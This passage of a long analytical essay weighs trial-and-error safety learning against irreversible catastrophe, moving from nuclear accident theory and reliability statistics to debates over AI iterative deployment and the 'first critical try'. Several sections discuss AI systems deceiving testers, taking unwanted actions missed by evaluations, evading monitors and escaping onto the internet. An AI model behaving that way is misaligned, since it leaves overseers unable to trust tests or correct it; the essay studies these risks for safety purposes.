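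The high-reliability studies have a similar weakness. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Its record is therefore not evidence that good organization overcomes tight coupling.

The organizations in those studies also understood their technology unusually well. Dulac and colleagues quote La Porte and Consolini's description of people working with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". By contrast, the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, at least if their backups failed too, and NASA flew it with over 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not completely resolved. An organization with a new technology is more likely to be in NASA's position than an air traffic control centre's, so it has less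 reason to expect that good habits alone will keep it safe.

### Reliable systems that are unsafe

Leveson and colleagues think the two schools have talked past each other partly because both confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its designers specified, whereas a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A fuse that blows too easily is unreliable but may be safe, and an accident can happen even when every component works as specified.

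In November 1979 the warning computers were reliable in the sense that they quickly delivered a false report to every command post that was supposed to receive it, and the official account could truthfully call this proper operation. Nuclear weapons must always work when a president orders their use and never explode otherwise, and changes that serve the first goal can make the second harder to achieve.

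The distinction affects what an organization can learn from its records. If staff report only broken parts and departures from procedure, they will miss accidents that are developing while everyone follows the rules and every machine works. Staff can find these accidents only by asking in advance which conditions would be dangerous and checking whether the design permits those conditions.

### Turner's incubation period

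Barry Turner's theory of incubation is a different explanation of why organizations overlook danger. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Turner used the reports of British public inquiries to trace disasters to their origins. One of these disasters was the collapse of a heap of colliery waste onto a school and houses at Aberfan in Wales in 1966, which killed 144 people, most of them children. Earlier heaps had slipped, and local people had complained about the danger. But the coal industry was used to thinking of accidents as happening underground, and its officials gave the heaps little attention.

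The incubation period begins when events start to depart from what people believe about a hazard and the precautions it needs, and nobody notices. Different people hold different pieces of the evidence, they focus on a more familiar danger, and experts dismiss complaints from outsiders. People see how the earlier signs fitted together only after something happens that nobody can reconcile with the old beliefs. Diane Vaughan later described a related process at NASA, the normalization of deviance, in which engineers gradually accepted a warning sign as normal.

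This account is more hopeful than Perrow's in one respect. Turner's disasters leave evidence for years beforehand, so an organization that collected the evidence and took it seriously could act in time. Perrow's accidents can develop within minutes from interactions that no one could have predicted. Still, Turner did not think acting on the evidence would always succeed. *Barry Turner*, an article on his work, quotes his view that "there are limits on our ability to reduce uncertainty" and to prevent disaster.

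The two accounts can also describe the same system at different times. Scott Snook studied a 1994 friendly-fire incident over Iraq and argued, in Roberto's summary, that an organization may be loosely coupled on most days and become tightly coupled in rare situations. Warnings can then accumulate for years before a crisis removes the slack that kept them harmless. The missile warning system may have been like this, since its officers had time to question a strange display in peacetime but might have had less in a confrontation.

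Turner's method is harder to use before a disaster than after one. Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick out the few signs that mattered, while the people on duty see those signs among many others. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate sensor readings in the 18 months to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. The six-second anomaly of 28 May came amid these conferences, and only the alert six days later showed that it had been a warning.

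## AI developers: learning through deployment or facing a single critical attempt

NORAD's officers had to learn from faults in equipment that was already in use. Companies that build advanced AI have more control over their failures because they decide how capable each new system will be, who may use it and when. They can therefore hope to make their mistakes while the systems are still too weak to do great harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has based much of its safety policy on this hope. Critics answer that developers will eventually build a system whose first serious failure nobody can correct, and that experience with weaker systems may not prepare anyone for it.

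Both sides use "alignment" for the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is their usual term for AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

### The case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems so that experience with each informs the safeguards of the next. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) proposed putting weaker versions of the technology into use to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios, which also worry the critics.

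OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it would be hard to plan well without practical experience. It also argued that a gradual transition would give governments time to write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. The company said its best safety work had come from studying its most capable models, which suggests that researchers who worked only on weak systems would fall behind on safety problems. It added that it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

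Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that the policy depends on seeing AI progress as continuous. On this view, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In what OpenAI called a discontinuous world, AI passes suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming society. Developers can only rehearse for that moment, by treating present systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2, an early text generator that it withheld at first for fear of misuse.

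The case for learning through deployment resembles Wildavsky's defence of many small trials, but Wildavsky relied on many independent people making separate mistakes. In AI development, a few companies run a sequence of trials, each with a more powerful system than the last. Their errors will stay small only if each increase in power is small and the company notices any failure before the next increase.

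The main advantage of real use over laboratory tests is that it exposes a system to situations its testers did not think of. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff began limited, monitored use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and the model took unwanted actions of kinds that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately.

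When engineers replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. This was a complete cycle of trial-and-error learning, and the new tests record what went wrong for the organization's future use. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and warned that the failures tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks.

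OpenAI said that it might limit the deployment of a riskier model by confining it to a restricted environment, offering it only to trusted users, or releasing tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. The company also planned to use several layers of defence, so that an accident would happen only if all of them failed. It described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

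Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the 2025 statement, accusing the company of rewriting its own history. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage thought the statement subtly tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such a standard might be tolerable when failures are recoverable, but when a failure is catastrophic, the incontrovertible evidence might be the catastrophe itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the document was strong given its assumptions but strongly disagreed with several of them.

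By late 2026 OpenAI was placing more of its safeguards before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes safeguards at three stages. Researchers first contain models in isolated computing environments. When staff begin to use a model internally, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the company guards against misuse and misalignment.

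Two months earlier, OpenAI had gone further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI acknowledged that developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

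Both documents partly support the critics. If a model can do serious harm while its developers are training or testing it, the trial begins long before release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, similarly noted in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. And if each level of capability brings new complexity, the continuous world described in the 2025 statement may be less continuous for safety.

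OpenAI's leaders have also begun to discuss trials that nobody should run. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. In another policy statement, OpenAI pledged to work for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Iterative deployment could continue under both proposals, though it may need an upper limit.

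### The case for a single critical attempt

The opposing argument goes back at least to *Existential Risks* (2002) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale. Bostrom classified dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk threatens everyone and permits no recovery, because it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. Bostrom wrote that society cannot approach such risks by trial and error because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People have to foresee new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

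Bostrom doubted that existing institutions would do this well. Those institutions developed through experience with dangers that recur and leave survivors. The paper's examples include Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas disaster, epidemics and both world wars. No one has lived through an existential disaster, so people have not had a chance to adjust their fears or policies to one. Everyone also benefits from prevention whether or not they pay for it, so each company and country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

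Bostrom's first man-made example is the first atomic test, in 1945. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could not test this on a smaller atmosphere, so they had to rely on calculation. Ignition was in fact physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. Bostrom's list of future dangers includes a superintelligence whose makers mistakenly give it a destructive goal. The physicists had a tested theory to calculate with, but AI developers have no comparable theory for checking in advance whether they have made that mistake.

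Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first use of an AI system powerful enough that a failure of its safety could not be corrected afterwards. The essay treats alignment as possible in principle. Yudkowsky expected that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would find out which ideas worked, as they do in other sciences, and that with a textbook from a century in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

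Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* compares AI alignment to the history of neural networks. For decades most networks used sigmoids, mathematical functions that made them fragile and hard to train. A much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better, but researchers took decades to discover it and show that it worked. Yudkowsky predicts that the first critical try will rely on the alignment equivalent of sigmoids, because nobody will have had time to find the better method.

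Yudkowsky argues that a careful company cannot escape the problem by building only weak systems, because computing hardware is widespread and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within about two years of the leading one, so researchers have limited time as well as only one attempt.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into two periods, before and after a system could kill everyone if it tried. In the second period, engineers have to rely on ideas they could test only in the first. One comparison is with space probes, which engineers can test at length on the ground but usually cannot reach for repairs after launch.

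### The argument as premises and conclusion

The argument has three premises:

1. Developers have to work out how to make AI safe on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, since a mistake on a stronger one might leave nobody able to correct it.
2. Their methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough to cause one.
3. That system will differ from the weaker ones in ways that can defeat the methods, and developers may not discover those differences beforehand.

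Success on every weaker system therefore would not show that the methods will work on the first critical try. If they do not, developers cannot use the failure to improve them.

The first two premises follow almost automatically once someone decides to build a system whose failure would be irreversible. Most of the disagreement is about the third, which is a claim about how AI systems change as they grow stronger. Yudkowsky's conclusion that humanity is on course for near-certain extinction requires a more demanding version of this premise, in which the differences between weaker and stronger systems will defeat every method developers are likely to have ready in time. Someone could reject that version and still think the risk is far too high to accept.

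*AGI Ruin* gives several reasons to expect such differences. A more capable system has more options, including some its developers have never seen a system use. It may also reason in ways that weaker systems do not, and a problem developers fixed in a weaker system may return in a stronger one. Developers cannot train away lethal behaviour directly, because they would have to let the system behave lethally to correct it.

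Deception would be especially damaging to trial and error. A system could behave well in tests because it had worked out that its developers would otherwise change it, so a good result could mean either that the system is safe or that it is deceiving its testers. The nuclear industry does not have this problem, since a pump runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

Yudkowsky used this possibility to make a rough estimate. Suppose superintelligence brings 20 distinct alignment problems, which emerge one by one as systems grow stronger. If nobody knows where deception falls in that order, a neutral guess would put it in the middle, so about ten of the problems would first appear after systems had begun to hide their problems. The estimate would need revising if any evidence about the real order emerged.

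Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. According to *AGI Ruin*, this helps only to the extent that they foresee all the problems that will matter, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arise. High-reliability organizations face much the same limits with their simulators.

None of this requires AI to improve in a sudden jump. A prisoner who secretly adds a few centimetres to a rope every day looks well behaved to the guards until the rope reaches the ground and the prisoner escapes. The prisoner's behaviour changes overnight even though the rope grew steadily, because escape became possible only at a certain length. OpenAI's continuous world makes premise 3 less likely, since neighbouring systems resemble each other in most respects. The premise could still be true, because the last system too weak to cause a catastrophe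 and the first one strong enough are also neighbours.

### The reply that earlier attempts still teach a great deal

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, answered within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often moved from that claim to a different one, which Christiano rejected, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

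The space probe example shows that the two claims are very different. Engineers cannot repeat a launch if the probe fails on the way to Mars, but they can still learn from years of ground tests. They shake the probe, freeze it, run its software thousands of times, and repair what breaks. The mission is still risky because conditions in space differ from those on the ground, but it is much less risky than it would be without the tests.

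A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether developers can learn from earlier failures. Suppose they must take ten steps from today's AI to the first system that could cause a catastrophe, and that their safety methods have a 90 per cent chance of continuing to work at each step. If they could not learn from any failure, the chance that the methods would still work at the tenth step would be about 35 per cent. If they found and repaired every failure before moving on, only the last step would matter, and the chance would be 90 per cent. If they found and repaired half of the failures and the rest stayed hidden until the end, it would be about 57 per cent.

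Even a 90 per cent chance of success would leave a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and the last step may well be harder than the others. Christiano also took the risk seriously, and in the discussion that followed the post put the chance of humanity losing control of its future in this way closer to 20 per cent than to near-certainty.

*AGI Ruin* grants that "we can gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems", and Yudkowsky did not explicitly claim that earlier attempts teach nothing. He and Christiano therefore disagree about how much of that information will still apply on the critical try. On premise 3, Christiano accepts that weak and strong systems will differ, but expects developers to discover and solve many of the important problems on weak ones.

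Christiano also answered the estimate about deception. He argued that researchers can study deception before it arises naturally, for example by building small models that deceive and testing ways to catch them. Solving deception would make the later problems visible, so researchers could study those too. If they fail to solve it, they have already lost, however many other problems deception was hiding. Yudkowsky's condition about laboratory solutions still applies, though, because a method that catches a weak deceiver might miss a stronger one.

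In most engineering, makers have to solve the problem when a product does not work. Christiano also conceded that AI developers can study toy versions of alignment failures, see that they have no good answer, and still build the more powerful system. Nor can they tell clearly from experience which toy versions resemble the real danger. Christiano thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but affected the scientific problem much less. So even if companies can learn enough from weaker systems, the outcome depends on whether they act on what they learn. High-reliability theorists think organizations can do this, but Sagan found that nuclear commands often failed to.

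Trial and error also becomes less useful if the last step is much larger than the earlier ones. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually and predictably until it can do research by itself, then leaps to superintelligence unless someone interrupts the process. The hard part would be stopping at a system that can do research but is not yet far more capable than people. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI warned that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and suggested that developers might need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments.

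### The view that society can correct errors

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question an assumption that Christiano and Yudkowsky share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how capable the models are. With Rishi Bommasani, they kept this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), even though they called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

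For instance, a hospital that wants AI to prescribe drugs has to connect it to patient records, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators. If the first hospitals to do so discover a serious fault, the others can wait. Slower adoption keeps more failures local and gives other organizations more time to learn from them, which restores the conditions Wildavsky wanted.

Narayanan and Kapoor also centred their approach to AI risks on resilience, which Wildavsky had preferred to anticipation. Resilience can help even when nobody has predicted exactly what will go wrong. For example, tested backups help a city restore its services after a cyberattack, whether a criminal, a foreign state or a misaligned AI caused it. Premises 1 and 2 assume that developers will at some point run a system whose failure nobody can correct. Resilience and slow adoption make this less likely,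 because a system would have to do more damage before recovery became impossible.

The 2026 essay does not rule out that AI will automate AI research, but it does not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. It argues that AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as proofs that a computer can check, is pulling further ahead of its performance on open-ended tasks. If that gap lasts, a system might become superhuman at mathematics while remaining much worse at the improvisation it would need to defeat human opposition. If the gap closes, this part of the essay's argument becomes much weaker.

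Their argument applies best to failures that spread through products and institutions, and less well to failures that don't depend on adoption. Several of the scenarios in *AGI Ruin* begin with a system that gains unauthorized access to the internet and then hires people or takes over computers. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would do little to delay such a system, although better computer security might. AI companies also tend to be the first to adopt their own models, and a company may give a new model a large role in its research months before any outside institution could notice a fault.

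## What a record without catastrophe can prove

No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, and no AI system has yet caused the kind of disaster that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe. Sagan and the critics of Perrow drew opposite conclusions from the nuclear record. Simple mathematics resolves part of this disagreement, because a clean record rules out high failure rates but is compatible with a wide range of lower ones, some of which are still far too high when a failure would be catastrophic.

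### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

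The true rate may be far below the bound. A clean record of 1,000 trials is not enough to distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in 1,000 trials on average, because the second will produce such a record 37 per cent of the time.

In 2009, Leveson and colleagues could point to more than 60 years without an accidental nuclear detonation. If each year is one trial, 60 clean years put the upper bound on the detonation rate at about 5 per cent a year, or one every 20 years. Counting weapons instead of years doesn't tighten the bound. An arsenal of 20,000 weapons would build up 1.2 million weapon-years, which gives a bound of 2.5 in a million per weapon per year, or again 5 per cent a year across the arsenal. The record therefore refutes the expectation of a detonation every decade, but an arsenal that averaged one a century would have had a better than even chance of producing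 the same record.

Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, their estimate of how likely each failure rate is before they see any trials. If they consider every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance that the next trial fails after n successes is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.1 per cent after 1,000 successes. This is lower than the 0.3 per cent from the rule of three because it averages over the possible rates instead of setting a cautious limit.

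The choice of prior matters most when trials are few. Engineers who understand a design very well might start with as much confidence as a million clean trials would give them. A thousand actual clean trials would then hardly change their estimate, and nearly all their confidence would still come from their understanding of the design.

### The limits of testing

Safety engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it could still have roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

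"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who begins with no opinion about a program's reliability, and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). A year without failure therefore gives only an even chance of a second, and an even chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years.

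At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached similar figures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

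Finding and fixing faults helps less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

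Backups reduce the risk much less if they tend to fail together. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program that runs once a second, each version fails once in a million runs, and the computer follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in any hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, it could be as high as 1 per cent.

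Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If the programs were more reliable, testers might never discover that their failures were correlated. For example, if joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, testers would probably see none in a century of testing.

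The same caution applies to the layers of defence that OpenAI plans for its models. The chance that all the layers fail equals the product of their failure rates only if the failures are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing systems so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, engineers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times the plant needed it. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests without a failure could support that figure, and separate protection would have to provide the rest of the safety.

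### Changing the system

These calculations assume that the system stays the same, but trial-and-error learning changes it. A repair may make a system much safer, but the earlier trials tested the unrepaired system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. The only way they saw to become confident in a repair was to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

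Pooling the records of successive versions can hide this problem. Suppose a company runs ten versions of a product for 1,000 trials each and sees no failures. The 10,000 trials bound the average failure rate of the ten versions at 0.03 per cent. But only 1,000 of those trials tested the latest version, so the bound on its failure rate is still 0.3 per cent, and it could be the only version of the ten that can fail.

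Engineers can carry some confidence over from one version to the next if each change is small and they understand how the parts interact. Littlewood and Strigini accept this as an argument for gradual improvement, provided each version stays in service long enough to build a convincing record. AI developers often replace a model within months, and the new one may differ from the old in ways that nobody has measured.

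A developer could instead count whole models as trials of its safety methods. By the formula above, ten successes in ten trials leave a one in twelve chance that the next model fails. Littlewood and Strigini thought this kind of calculation was probably optimistic even for ordinary software, because it depends on the next project being similar to the previous ones.

Conditions can change even when the system does not. NORAD's officers could have dismissed a thousand false alerts in peacetime without ever being tested in a crisis.

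### Counting precursors

Precursors are more common than catastrophes, so they seem to offer a way to estimate the risk sooner. The calculation is:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor escalates

The hypothetical airport in the discussion of near misses used this formula, and the weak point was the chance of escalation. An organization could try to estimate that chance from the precursors. For instance, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and none ended in catastrophe. If the 44 were a random sample, the rule of three would put the chance of escalation below about 7 per cent.

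That limit is weak. If 44 such incidents happened every year, it would allow three catastrophes a year (44 × 3/44). One year without a catastrophe gives the same limit, even if no one counts the incidents. The number of incidents cancels out, so recording more harmless ones does not by itself lower the upper limit on the catastrophe rate.

The 44 are also not a random sample. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, chose 18 of them because they seemed the most interesting of the many cases of cheating in its tests. Most of the others came from companies' public reports, and worse incidents may have gone undetected or unreported. The list could therefore make incidents look more severe than they usually are, because METR chose striking cases, or less severe, because the worst ones may be missing.

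Precursors become much more informative when investigators can work out what kept each event from becoming a catastrophe. The American programme for nuclear precursors does this. In its report for 2024, Hunter describes how staff began with 165 reports of unusual events from nuclear plants, screened out 141, analysed the other 24 and classified nine as precursors. A tenth precursor came from inspectors' findings.

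For events that need their own analysis, staff enter what failed into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. On 24 July 2024, for example, one of the South Texas reactors lost its outside power supply and shut down automatically, and emergency generators and backup water pumps started. Analysts put the chance that such an event would lead to core damage at four in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls a precursor important if this chance is at least one in 10,000 and significant if it is at least one in 1,000.

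The programme can reveal a growing weakness before anyone is hurt. Hunter found 16 precursors involving failed emergency generators in three years, matching the most in any three-year period of the programme's history. The increase was not statistically significant over the decade as a whole, but the regulator can still use it to decide where to look.

Hunter found no significant rise in any group of precursors and concluded that the plants were managing their risks effectively. But with so few precursors, and most of the estimated risk in two of them, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate increase in the danger of a meltdown.

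### Predicted and observed meltdowns

These analyses take the chance of escalation from models, which researchers can check against past meltdowns. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, found four core-melt accidents at power reactors. Their fuller account, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, divides these by 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, which gives one accident per 3,700 reactor-years. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few accidents, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one per 1,442 reactor-years to one per 13,548.

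An official US study in 1975 predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate worldwide, the chance of four or more accidents by 2011 would have been about 0.7 per cent. Rose and Sweeting concluded that severe accidents were more likely than experts had expected, and that the record supported Perrow's view.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The 1975 study covered typical American reactors, whereas the four accidents include Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design. Rose and Sweeting also cite later studies whose estimates for particular reactors range from one in 250,000 to about one in 2,900, which is above the observed rate. The average also combines old and new plants. According to Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, another team found that the rate of nuclear accidents, most of them much smaller than a meltdown, fell from the late 1970s and again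 after Chernobyl.

Researchers don't agree on which accidents to count. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima appear on both Raju's list and Rose and Sweeting's. Raju counted the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima separately, while Rose and Sweeting counted them as one accident because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three.

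Raju considered the data too limited to estimate the true accident rate reliably and asked only whether the industry's predictions could be right. Manufacturers had claimed rates for new designs as low as one core-damage accident in ten million reactor-years. Raju found these claims almost impossible to reconcile with the record, even after allowing for rapid improvements in safety. But the accidents happened at older reactors, so they are more direct evidence against the method of prediction than against any new design. Testing such a claim by experience alone would take 30 million reactor-years without a core-damage accident, or nearly 70,000 years with 443 reactors running.

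Fukushima also shows how a prediction can go wrong. The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

Sometimes the record already contains a failure that people do not know about. *Comments on "WASH-1400"*, a letter answering a 1981 paper, discusses what to conclude from the absence of core melts in reactors of the main American type. Part of the core at Three Mile Island had melted in 1979, but engineers did not learn how much until they examined the inside of the reactor years later.

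Even if the models were too optimistic, that would support only part of Perrow's theory. The accidents are evidence that analysts missed or underestimated some paths to a meltdown, but they don't show that better design could not have closed those paths.

### Selected organizations and survivors

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when researchers choose an organization because of it, as the Berkeley group did. Suppose 100 organizations each have a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year. After 20 years, about 67 of them will have had none. A researcher who studied those 67 might credit their training or culture, although they were no safer than the others. Over the next 20 years, about 22 of them would have at least one catastrophe. The Berkeley researchers also watched people at work, so their case has support beyond accident records.

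Selection also distorts the record when a catastrophe could leave no one to study it. Suppose each of 100 planets has a 50 per cent chance of a disaster, and the disaster kills everyone nine times out of ten. On average, 50 planets escape the disaster and five of the other 50 have survivors. The disaster struck half of all the planets, but only about 9 per cent of the planets with people on them have it in their past. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that survivors who estimate such risks from their own history will therefore tend to underestimate them.

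The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagreed in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts that people can't observe a past catastrophe that would have wiped them out, but denies that this biases their estimates of the risk. One reason to agree is that survival is itself evidence about the risk. If the disaster has probability P, a planet has a 1 − P chance of escaping it and still having people to notice, and an outside observer would use the same number. Survivors misjudge the risk only if they treat their own existence as certain from the start and so learn nothing from it.

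That reply seems right if people may count their own existence as evidence, which philosophers dispute. For AI the answer makes little practical difference so far. Even if survival counts in full, the four years since ChatGPT appeared put an upper bound of just over 50 per cent on the annual chance of catastrophe. (With so few trials the rule of three is too rough, so this figure uses the exact formula.)

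### Learning when some errors are permanent

The same problem arises in machine learning theory. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. Many algorithms are proven to approach the best possible average performance, but they do so essentially by trying every kind of behaviour. This works if a bad choice does little harm and the learner can then choose again.

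Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. A learner has two actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the learner can find out only by taking an action it can't undo. Some researchers avoid the difficulty by judging a learner only on how well it does from its current position. By that standard, a learner in Hell counts as a success, because no action available to it would do any better.

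A learner therefore needs something besides its own trials, such as actions it already knows are safe or someone to ask. Plaut and colleagues proved that a learner can do almost as well as a mentor, while asking for help less and less often, if it recognizes unfamiliar situations and if what it learns in one situation applies to similar ones. High-reliability organizations similarly defer to whoever knows most about a problem.

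The proof has limits that matter for a new technology. It compares the learner with its mentor, so if the mentor would make a fatal mistake, the learner may make it too. The guarantee also weakens quickly in more complicated situations. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper bound on the gap between learner and mentor shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Cutting that bound to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10. A learner may do better than the bound, but nobody can count on that in advance.

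### Evidence that could settle the dispute

More clean years will eventually provide useful evidence where the technology changes slowly. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, 443 reactors should have about three core melts in 25 years, and the chance of having none would be about 5 per cent. A clean quarter-century would be good evidence that the rate had fallen or had never been so high. It would take about 300 clean years to bring the upper bound on a nuclear arsenal's annual risk of catastrophe down to 1 per cent.

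Close calls could provide evidence sooner if investigators established what kept each one from becoming a catastrophe. If most had only one barrier left, as in the crash at Goldsboro, Sagan's reading would gain support. If several barriers had remained, and tests showed that they rarely failed together, luck would explain less of the clean record. The investigators would need to examine every close call, or a random sample, since organizations may selectively remember the ones that make their safeguards look good.

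Researchers could also choose organizations before knowing how their records will turn out, note which have the habits that high-reliability theorists recommend, and follow them all. Catastrophes would be too rare to compare between the groups, but serious precursors might be common enough.

AI developers have an advantage over reactor operators here because they can run many copies of a model at once. They could run three million test tasks, and they could also stage 30,000 attempts to get past two safeguards together. If none succeeded, the chance of both safeguards failing on such an attempt would be below about one in 10,000. That figure would apply only to the model and safeguards they tested, and only if the staged attempts resembled real ones and the model did not behave differently because it recognized a test.

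## Whether near misses warn or reassure

High-reliability theory depends on people treating a near miss as a warning. But as March, Sproull and Tamuz noted, a near collision can also look like proof that pilots know how to avoid collisions. Which interpretation is right depends on whether near misses happen more often in dangerous systems than in safe ones.

Suppose engineers think a new design is equally likely to be good or bad. A good design works cleanly 80 per cent of the time, has a near miss 10 per cent of the time and fails 10 per cent of the time. For a bad design the figures are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. Before the first use, the engineers should put the chance of failure at 20 per cent. If that use ends in a near miss, they should raise their estimate to 25 per cent, because near misses are three times as common with the bad design. But if they record it simply as a success, they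 will lower the estimate to just under 19 per cent.

### How people judge a lucky escape

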